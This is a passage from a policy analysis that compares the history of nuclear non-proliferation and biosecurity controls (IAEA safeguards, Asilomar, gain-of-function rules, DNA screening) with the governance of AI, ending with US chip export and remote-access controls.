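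The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) points out that it also refused strict monitoring and sanctions. Each side had reason to fear the other's timetable. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had bombs, and the Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm before they could check that others were keeping their promises. Baruch's plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

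*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would see an AI agreement the same way if it locked in one country's lead. Another, by Zaidi and Dafoe, stresses how seriously powerful people took such proposals between 1944 and 1951, when the shock of the bomb made radical ideas respectable for a time.

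Some researchers want to revive the idea of an international monopoly and apply it to dangerous AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that this would need less invasive monitoring than other arrangements, though it might erode national sovereignty. They think it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly would be more feasible than the alternatives.

### Peaceful help in exchange for inspection

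In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a different approach, known as Atoms for Peace. Countries with nuclear technology would share its peaceful uses, and an international agency would help keep nuclear material out of bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote and inspect nuclear power.

A country might accept such a deal even if nobody could force it to. *The IAEA Solution* models a race in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If both gain more from this exchange than from racing, each has a reason to keep the agreement. But when being ahead is very valuable, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries falls within certain ranges.

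The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the exchange general. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspection. In return, Article IV gave them access to peaceful technology, and Article VI committed members to negotiate an end to the arms race. Article X lets a member leave if it judges that extraordinary events threaten its highest interests.

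The treaty's aims do not fit together perfectly. The course Nuclear Policy 101 (2021) argues that readers have to decide whether fear of the bomb's spread or fear of a superpower arms race should guide how they interpret it. Many countries were wary of the treaty at first. An article translated in JPRS's *Worldwide Report Nuclear Development and Proliferation* says that China, France, India, Brazil and Argentina stayed out, and that West Germany led the debate over access to technology. Nearly every country has since joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never have.

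Help with peaceful nuclear programs can also spread the means to make bombs. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Trager notes that some critics think the IAEA system has done more harm than good, because help with nuclear power led countries to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. But a country that is refused help and builds its own plants has less reason to let inspectors in. The National Academies describe a continuing American debate between "denial" of sensitive technology and "constructive engagement" with countries that want nuclear power.

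### Counting the material

IAEA safeguards work much like a bank audit. For each plant, inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material that should be there with the amount they find:

M = B + R − S − E

B is the stock at the beginning of the period, R is what the plant received, S is what it sent out, E is the stock at the end, and M is the amount missing. Cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

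Small measurement errors matter in a large plant. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb could take 8 kilograms of plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Even perfect records of nuclear material cover only the plants and material that inspectors know about.

Suppliers tightened their export rules after India's test. *Nuclear Policies in Transition* reports that planned sales of sensitive nuclear plants to South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan and Brazil had already raised doubts about the system. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 it published a list of equipment that members would export only if the buyer accepted safeguards on it. Since 1992 members have generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection of all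 their nuclear activities. The rules stop one supplier from winning a contract by demanding weaker safeguards, though members made an exception for India in 2008.

Such controls took time to have an effect. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* that an American law meant to strengthen international controls had achieved little in the short term, but still considered it a useful long-term agenda.

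### Kennedy's forecast and today's number

At a news conference on March 21, 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer he imagined as many as 25, as Gard (2012) recounts in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*. By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which has never confirmed having weapons. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

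Inspection and supplier controls explain only part of the difference. Kennedy was warning of a danger to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, so his numbers are a poor estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb had little use for one. The treaty's large membership is weaker evidence of its effect than it seems, because a country that did not want a bomb gave up nothing by signing.

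Countries that wanted a bomb and then stopped are better evidence. South Korea and Taiwan both began secret weapons work and gave it up under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for defence. The American threat to withdraw support probably mattered more than the treaty. Inspectors and reluctant suppliers can still help by slowing a programme down, which gives a protector more time to find it and intervene. Brazil and Argentina ended their nuclear rivalry by agreeing to inspect each other, before either had joined the treaty.

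A country without a powerful ally may instead want nuclear powers to promise not to use their weapons against it. In the 1990s debate over extending the treaty, the Federation of American Scientists argued that updating this promise would be much easier than setting a date for abolishing all nuclear weapons, as some developing countries wanted.

The treaty also served the countries that already had the bomb. Trager argues that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. In Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop further spread. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers see a shared benefit in restraint.

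### What inspectors missed

Israel built its bomb before the treaty existed. The United States sent visitors to Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1960s, and they reported no weapons work. Lahti's history covers the problems with those visits and an American attempt to secure Israeli restraint by guaranteeing arms supplies.

Iraq joined the treaty and let IAEA inspectors visit its main nuclear centre regularly while it secretly ran a large enrichment programme. The agency discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA drew up a voluntary agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples. But an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor.

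A network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan bypassed the suppliers' controls. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company involved in enriching uranium, and he took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that separate the atoms. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Firms and middlemen in several countries supplied parts, and often no single shipment revealed what they were for. Libya also received a bomb design, but even with the plans and the machines it struggled to make them work, and it was still far from a weapon when it abandoned its programme in 2003.

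Controls failed differently in North Korea, because inspectors did notice a problem. In 1992 their samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. A 1994 deal froze its known plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA can report a violation, but it depends on governments to act on it.

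### Castle Bravo

Experts have also misjudged nuclear technology while developing it. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual explosion was equal to 15 million, about two and a half times as much. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles.

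The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* describes it as a lithium compound with 40% lithium-6 and says the compound contributed far more energy than they expected. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which they had apparently treated as inert, although it also produced fuel for the explosion. But the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) said that exactly how and why they miscalculated was still secret.

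The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. All 23 crew members were exposed to radiation, and one died that September. The Navy had set up the danger area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect health.

Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) correct part of this story in *Castle Bravo*, a US defence agency report. They found that the designers had calculated before the test that 15 megatons was possible, though not expected. The staff based safety measures for their own personnel on the largest possible explosion, and one senior scientist planned for an even larger one. That may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited islands even at the predicted yield, because a smaller explosion would still have sent an enormous cloud into the stratosphere.

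The fallout forecast was the more serious mistake. At a briefing the night before, staff estimated that any fallout would take 12 to 15 hours to reach Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and concluded that none should get there. Fallout arrived within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The staff had allowed for uncertainty about the size of the explosion but relied on a much less certain forecast of where the fallout would go. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a model thoroughly for one danger but relying on untested assumptions about another.

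Castle Bravo led to better rules, but slowly. Public anger contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, nine years after the accident. Government control of a technology does not guarantee that it is handled carefully. Trager notes that the Soviet designers of the reactor type used at Chernobyl seem to have put efficiency ahead of safety.

### Safer weapons or fewer owners

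Once a rival has a dangerous technology, helping it avoid accidents can make everyone safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. Trager says the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares that sharing to working with China on AI safety.

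But offering help may also make acquiring the weapon easier or more respectable. Suppose nine countries have nuclear weapons and each has the same small chance of an accidental explosion. A lock that halves that chance is worth sharing unless doing so leads nine more countries to build bombs. If the lock lowers the chance by only 10%, sharing it has no net benefit if even one more country builds a bomb, because ten countries at 90% of the old risk have the same total risk as nine at the full risk. This calculation covers only accidents. Another nuclear country also makes deliberate use more likely, which further weakens the case for sharing.

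The United States had to decide how far to help Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons, which Pakistan had tested in 1998 without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but did not share its coded locks for weapons, partly because of concerns about the treaty. Pakistan was also wary of foreign locks, since they might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

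A general safety principle, such as requiring two people to authorise a nuclear launch, is easier to share than a complex safety device. Hatz summarises a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex devices requires close technical work and a high degree of trust. Each side risks exposing sensitive details of its own weapons, whereas a general principle reveals much less. The same problem could arise with AI if explaining a safety method means revealing how a model works.

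Sharing is easiest to defend when nobody expects the recipient to give up technology it already has. It is harder to defend when the recipient is still deciding whether to build the technology, or when other countries are watching to see how a new owner fares.

### How far the analogy holds

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that affect almost every part of the control system.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Powerful AI |
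|---|---|---|
| Material | Plutonium or enriched uranium, in amounts set by physics | Advanced chips, but a given ability needs fewer of them each year |
| Copying cost | Each bomb needs more fissile material | Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing |
| Visibility | Large plants and radioactive traces, though some sites stay hidden | Large data centres are visible, but copied weights are not |
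| Civilian value | Electricity, medicine and research | Useful in nearly every industry |
| Who holds it | Nine states | Companies, universities and individuals as well as states |
| Holder's understanding | Fairly good, with errors such as Castle Bravo | The developer may not know what aims the system has |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can do without. It argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because people can smuggle chips, competitors can learn to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them. AI is also far more widely useful than nuclear technology. The article recommends modeling AI governance on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International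 Civil Aviation Organization.

The article also argues that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This argument applies better to military advantage than to accidents. An outdated AI model can be as dangerous as it was when new, just as a bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city.

The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that AI gets cheaper and spreads in ways nuclear weapons do not. Published research can cut the cost of building a given AI system tenfold in a few years, but it does not cut a bomb's need for plutonium that way. The Nth Country physicists finished with only a bomb design, while someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product. Hatz notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on AI hardware, acknowledge that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and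 could undermine those controls.

Defenders of the analogy do not claim that AI could simply have its own IAEA. According to Hatz's review, Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved, if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods in advance. Trager favours limiting dangerous AI weapons to a few countries and offering security guarantees to those that go without. The countries with the weapons would then have a reason to enforce the limits, but also an advantage that others might resent.

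Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Secrecy is one example. Ord, another author in the review, points out that Soviet spies got into the American wartime bomb project despite its tight security. He concludes that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work until just before it builds powerful AI, because rivals close behind would leave it little time.

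The regulation of nuclear power may be a better guide to preventing AI accidents than the treaty against nuclear weapons. Hatz describes proposals that would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants must. Other proposals would require developers to carry insurance and pay for the damage if a system fails. Rules like these apply to careless owners with peaceful aims, while a weapons treaty mostly does not.

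But they also assume that someone can measure the risk. An IAEA inspector can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the plant's records. An inspector who visited the trading firm would find a legitimate business, a lawful copy of a public model and engineers who sincerely believed the model was safe.

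## What the control of biotechnology teaches

AI is more like biology than nuclear technology in how easily it can be copied, how much of the knowledge is public, and how widely it is used for good purposes. Nuclear inspectors can count plutonium, but a few microbes in a tube can become billions overnight. Anyone can look up the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and thousands of laboratories handle dangerous microbes for good medical reasons. Scientists and governments have tried to control biology's risks since the 1970s, with mixed results.

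### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the altered bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. No law required the pause, but nobody seems to have broken it.

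In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. Ordinary laboratories could do the safest experiments, while riskier experiments would need special facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The group advised against a few experiments altogether. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into rules for the institutions it supported. The NIH later relaxed the rules as most of the experiments turned out to be safe.

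Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop and keep their word. It is weaker evidence that stopping prevented a disaster, because the danger was probably smaller than people had feared. Agreement was also easier because the field was small, most of its scientists relied on public money, and hardly any companies had products to sell. Trager notes that biologists have led the regulation of gene editing ever since, but some high schools now teach it, and a meeting of 140 people could no longer speak for everyone able to do it.

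### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Trager explains that some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than other weapons they had, so checking compliance mattered less to them. The later treaty on chemical weapons includes monitoring, because governments considered those weapons more useful on the battlefield.

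The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it with a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many at institutes that supposedly did civilian research. Western governments learned how large the programme was after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Countries then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and might expose commercial and military secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

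Trager still thinks the convention has probably made biological weapons much less important. Only Syria has recently claimed to have any, and scientists could not openly admit to working on them. He accepts that nobody can be sure what countries would have built without the treaty. But a ban on weapons does little to prevent accidents, because a peaceful laboratory with poor safety practices doesn't violate it.

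### What laboratory accidents show

To prevent accidents, laboratories follow a scale of four biosafety levels, which an American government manual made standard in 1984. At level 1, staff handle microbes that rarely make healthy people ill and need little more than good hygiene. At level 4, they work in sealed rooms with filtered air, handling microbes that cause deadly diseases, often with no treatment. Choosing the right level requires knowing what is in the sample. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS, apparently from virus that laboratory staff wrongly believed they had killed. Nine people fell ill and one died. Ten years later, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar mistake with anthrax and may have exposed dozens of colleagues, though none fell ill. In both cases staff took fewer precautions because they were confident that the microbes were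 dead.

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that was downwind of the laboratory that day. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter without logging it, and the next shift started the machinery with no filter in place. The laboratory had plenty of money and expertise, but secrecy kept outsiders from checking its precautions or learning from the accident.

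Anthrax seldom passes from person to person, so the deaths stopped a few kilometres from the laboratory. Influenza does, and in 1977 a strain called H1N1, which had disappeared 20 years earlier, broke out in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Influenza normally changes every year, but this virus was nearly identical to samples from about 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer since then.

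How the virus got out is still disputed. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House said the likely cause was a laboratory accident or similar incident. Some virologists instead suspect a vaccine trial in which researchers gave people live virus without weakening it enough. This would help explain why the outbreak seems to have begun in several parts of China at about the same time. Chinese and Soviet scientists denied that their laboratories were the source, and nobody has produced records that settle the question.

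If either explanation is right, a mistake at one institution infected people across the world, and precautions at other laboratories could not have prevented it. The failure at Sverdlovsk was at least as serious, but its effects stayed local. So the least careful laboratory can determine the risk for everyone, but only if it handles something that spreads by itself. The record does not show that the least careful laboratories cause most accidents, since well-regarded ones have had them too. Careless laboratories may also report a smaller share of their accidents.

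One remedy is to let fewer laboratories hold dangerous pathogens. In 1978 smallpox killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The World Health Organization, which had already criticised that laboratory's facilities, kept persuading laboratories to destroy or hand over their smallpox samples. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet, officially held the virus.

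Another remedy is to make laboratories report their accidents. NIH's existing rules cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so an institution studying an unaltered natural virus can fall outside them. In August 2026 the agency proposed to replace these rules with ones that cover all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft would require institutions to report every incident at levels 3 and 4, including possible exposures, according to an NIH comparison (2026).

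### When one group goes ahead

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed between people. The researchers wanted to know whether it could begin to spread that way, and which changes to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an accident with the altered virus might cause the pandemic the research was meant to help prevent. Trager writes that the Dutch team's changes made the virus less deadly, but that its release could still have killed large numbers of people.

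An American advisory board reviewed the papers only after both teams had finished. In December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year. After seeing revised versions, the board supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and both appeared in full in 2012.

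By that stage reviewers could delay publication, but the viruses already existed and many scientists knew the main results. Suppressing one paper would also have achieved little, because two teams had succeeded independently. The reviewers had more effect on later work. In 2012 the US government began requiring reviews of some federally funded research on dangerous microbes. From 2014 to 2017 it also suspended funding for certain gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities.

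In 2017 Canadian researchers funded by a drug company revealed that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct virus, from mail-order DNA for $100,000, according to a Wired story transcribed by Podchaser. They hoped to develop a better vaccine. The work caused worry because it suggested that someone could make smallpox, a related virus, the same way, without access to the two laboratories that hold it. Smallpox killed more than 300 million people in the twentieth century. Two journals rejected the paper, but PLOS ONE published it in January 2018 after a committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

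Gregory Lewis, in an article cited by an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site, considered whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the person most optimistic about a step takes it for everyone. The same can happen among journals, because researchers can keep submitting a rejected paper until one accepts it. Both cases suggest that reviewers should look at a project before it begins, when they can still change or stop it.

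### Mirror life

Scientists have also tried to stop one technology before anyone can build it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life uses mainly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural predators could eat it. If it escaped, it might cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The scientists thought building one would take at least a decade and major investment, and they recommended that nobody try to build one or fund the work unless new evidence showed that mirror bacteria would be safe.

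Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror cells themselves. This made the warning more credible, because the people best placed to build one were giving something up. But they weren't giving up much, because no company relied on mirror bacteria and research on mirror molecules for medicine could continue. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for dangerous research, including work to create mirror organisms. The agreement has held so far, but no laboratory has yet been close to success and wanted to continue.

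### Rules attached to research money

Since 1976 the United States has controlled risky biology mainly by setting conditions on research grants. Setting conditions is quicker than passing a law, but presidents can change them just as quickly. A new policy on dangerous pathogens was due to start on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, the White House ordered its replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

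The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is stricter. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work likely to have outcomes such as making a microbe more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, if those outcomes could have serious consequences for society. Reviving an extinct microbe also counts. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virology, reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

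Researchers must first judge whether their own projects are dangerous and sign a statement of their conclusion. An overconfident researcher may judge wrongly, so funding agencies check every statement, and an independent body reviews borderline projects. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that deny any danger. Researchers whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise their least careful laboratories.

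SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion. Others told Infection Control Today, in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy also has a large gap, because it does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. The government can only encourage them to follow it, and would need a new law to stop their work. The policy might not have covered the horsepox researchers, who were in Canada and had a company's money.

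### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA instead of making it, so fairly few suppliers can check the orders of a great many customers. A supplier compares each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening in the United States developed in reaction to a series of events. The first came in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006, a Guardian reporter bought part of the smallpox genome by mail (*Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, The Scientist). An early article, *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology, argued for voluntary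 guidelines because formal regulations are slow to write and hard to update. The main suppliers adopted common guidelines, and most companies now screen.

But screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls screening largely "an honor system" (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). A supplier that skips screening may win the order, and one such supplier can undo the others' work. Suppliers that do screen can also miss dangerous orders. In a 2023 test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

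*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and that 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those would catch a particular dangerous order. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28). A buyer who tried three suppliers would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the first refusal led to an investigation. So suppliers need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep buyers from finding out which suppliers are lax.

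AI has made dangerous DNA orders harder to recognise. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins, with altered sequences that might still work in the same way. They ran the DNA sequences through four screening programs, some of which missed many. After several were updated, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have been harmful. The team told suppliers and governments about the weakness before publishing, and restricted access to the sensitive details.

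In November 2026 the White House issued a stronger screening policy. Anyone who receives federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that a government laboratory has tested. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a customer's laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use.

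Suppliers with only private customers can still ignore all this. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in an open letter calling for a law requiring screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). A national law would also have some effect abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that, even without a treaty, foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers.

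| American measure | Who must comply | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on funding dangerous research | Recipients of federal life-science money | Planned start in mid-November; institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees |
| NIH's draft biosafety rules | Institutions that NIH supports | Public comment closed on October 19 |
| DNA screening policy | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Begins in phases, with full force in October 2027 |
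| Screening bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | DNA suppliers, including those with only private customers | Not passed by mid-November |

### What carries over to AI

The closest AI equivalent of a DNA supplier is a company that rents out computing power. It also has many customers and could check who they are and what they plan to do. But an order for computing time reveals little about whether the resulting model will be misaligned, while a DNA sequence gives some evidence of danger. A developer who meant no harm would also pass most checks on identity and intentions. And a developer can run a small downloaded model on their own computer, with no supplier to check the order. Benchtop DNA synthesisers create a similar problem, but their manufacturers can build controls into each machine before selling it.

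Funding conditions have less force in AI. Many biologists depend on public grants, so losing them for five years is a serious threat. The leading AI companies raise billions of dollars privately, and a firm that alters a downloaded model may need no grant. Governments could still attach similar conditions to their own contracts and to research grants for universities. Rules that hold a whole institution responsible would suit large AI companies too, since one careless team can cause an accident that harms many people outside the company.

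Professional norms could help among frontier developers, who are few and, like the biologists at Asilomar, know one another. The case of mirror life suggests that the best time to agree on norms is before anyone has a product to protect, and for many kinds of AI that time has passed. Norms would be weaker among the thousands of people who modify open-weight models, because they have no common training, employer or funder and don't need a journal to accept their work. Researchers who find a weakness in AI safeguards could still follow the example of the 2025 protein study by helping others fix it before publishing.

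Biosafety levels are harder to copy. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is about to handle and can choose the level of containment to match, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do before training it, or even afterward. A developer could still start with strict isolation and relax it only as evidence of safety accumulates, as NIH did after Asilomar. That evidence can easily mislead people, however, as the SARS and anthrax accidents show.

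Biology also has a protection that AI loses once a model's weights are public, because a person with a virus's full sequence still needs materials and practical skill to make it. In a 2025 trial, novices with help from language models still struggled with laboratory work. An analysis of their conversations by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models often gave wrong advice, so the novices' difficulty came from bad advice as well as a lack of hands-on skill.

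## Measures to slow the spread of dangerous AI

A developer needs advanced chips and a capable model, which it can train, copy or download, to build a powerful AI system. Governments can try to limit access to both. The United States has gone furthest, because its companies design the best chips and many of the best models. Most American measures aim to keep AI from China, so they slow the spread of AI to careless developers only when the same rules also cover them.

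### Chips

The most advanced chips are the nearest thing AI has to enriched uranium, because only a handful of companies design them and even fewer can manufacture them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the best AI chips to China. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need special permission to supply.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a Chinese company that can't buy these chips has had three other ways to get computing power. It could rent time on chips in another country, have someone divert chips through a third country, or design its own chips and have a foundry outside China make them.

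Suspected smuggling can continue for a long time before anyone acts. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. About a year after that referral, on November 23, 2026, it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List.

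American policy has also changed direction. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

Until recently, renting chips abroad seemed legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, had advised that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything. In November 2026, BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls this way (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

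Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. Overseas subsidiaries of those companies count too. The seller has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew that the centre would provide more than the set amount to such companies.

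Exceeding the limit takes 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The same training would take about five months on 757 H100s. The rule therefore restricts the largest training runs, but a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to train another V3 without anyone needing a licence.

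The rule has other gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts data centres that provide computing power only for systems that recommend products or content. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule. BIS had earlier supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress never passed it.

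Congress may now tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Match Act would further limit sales of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require some form of location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips.

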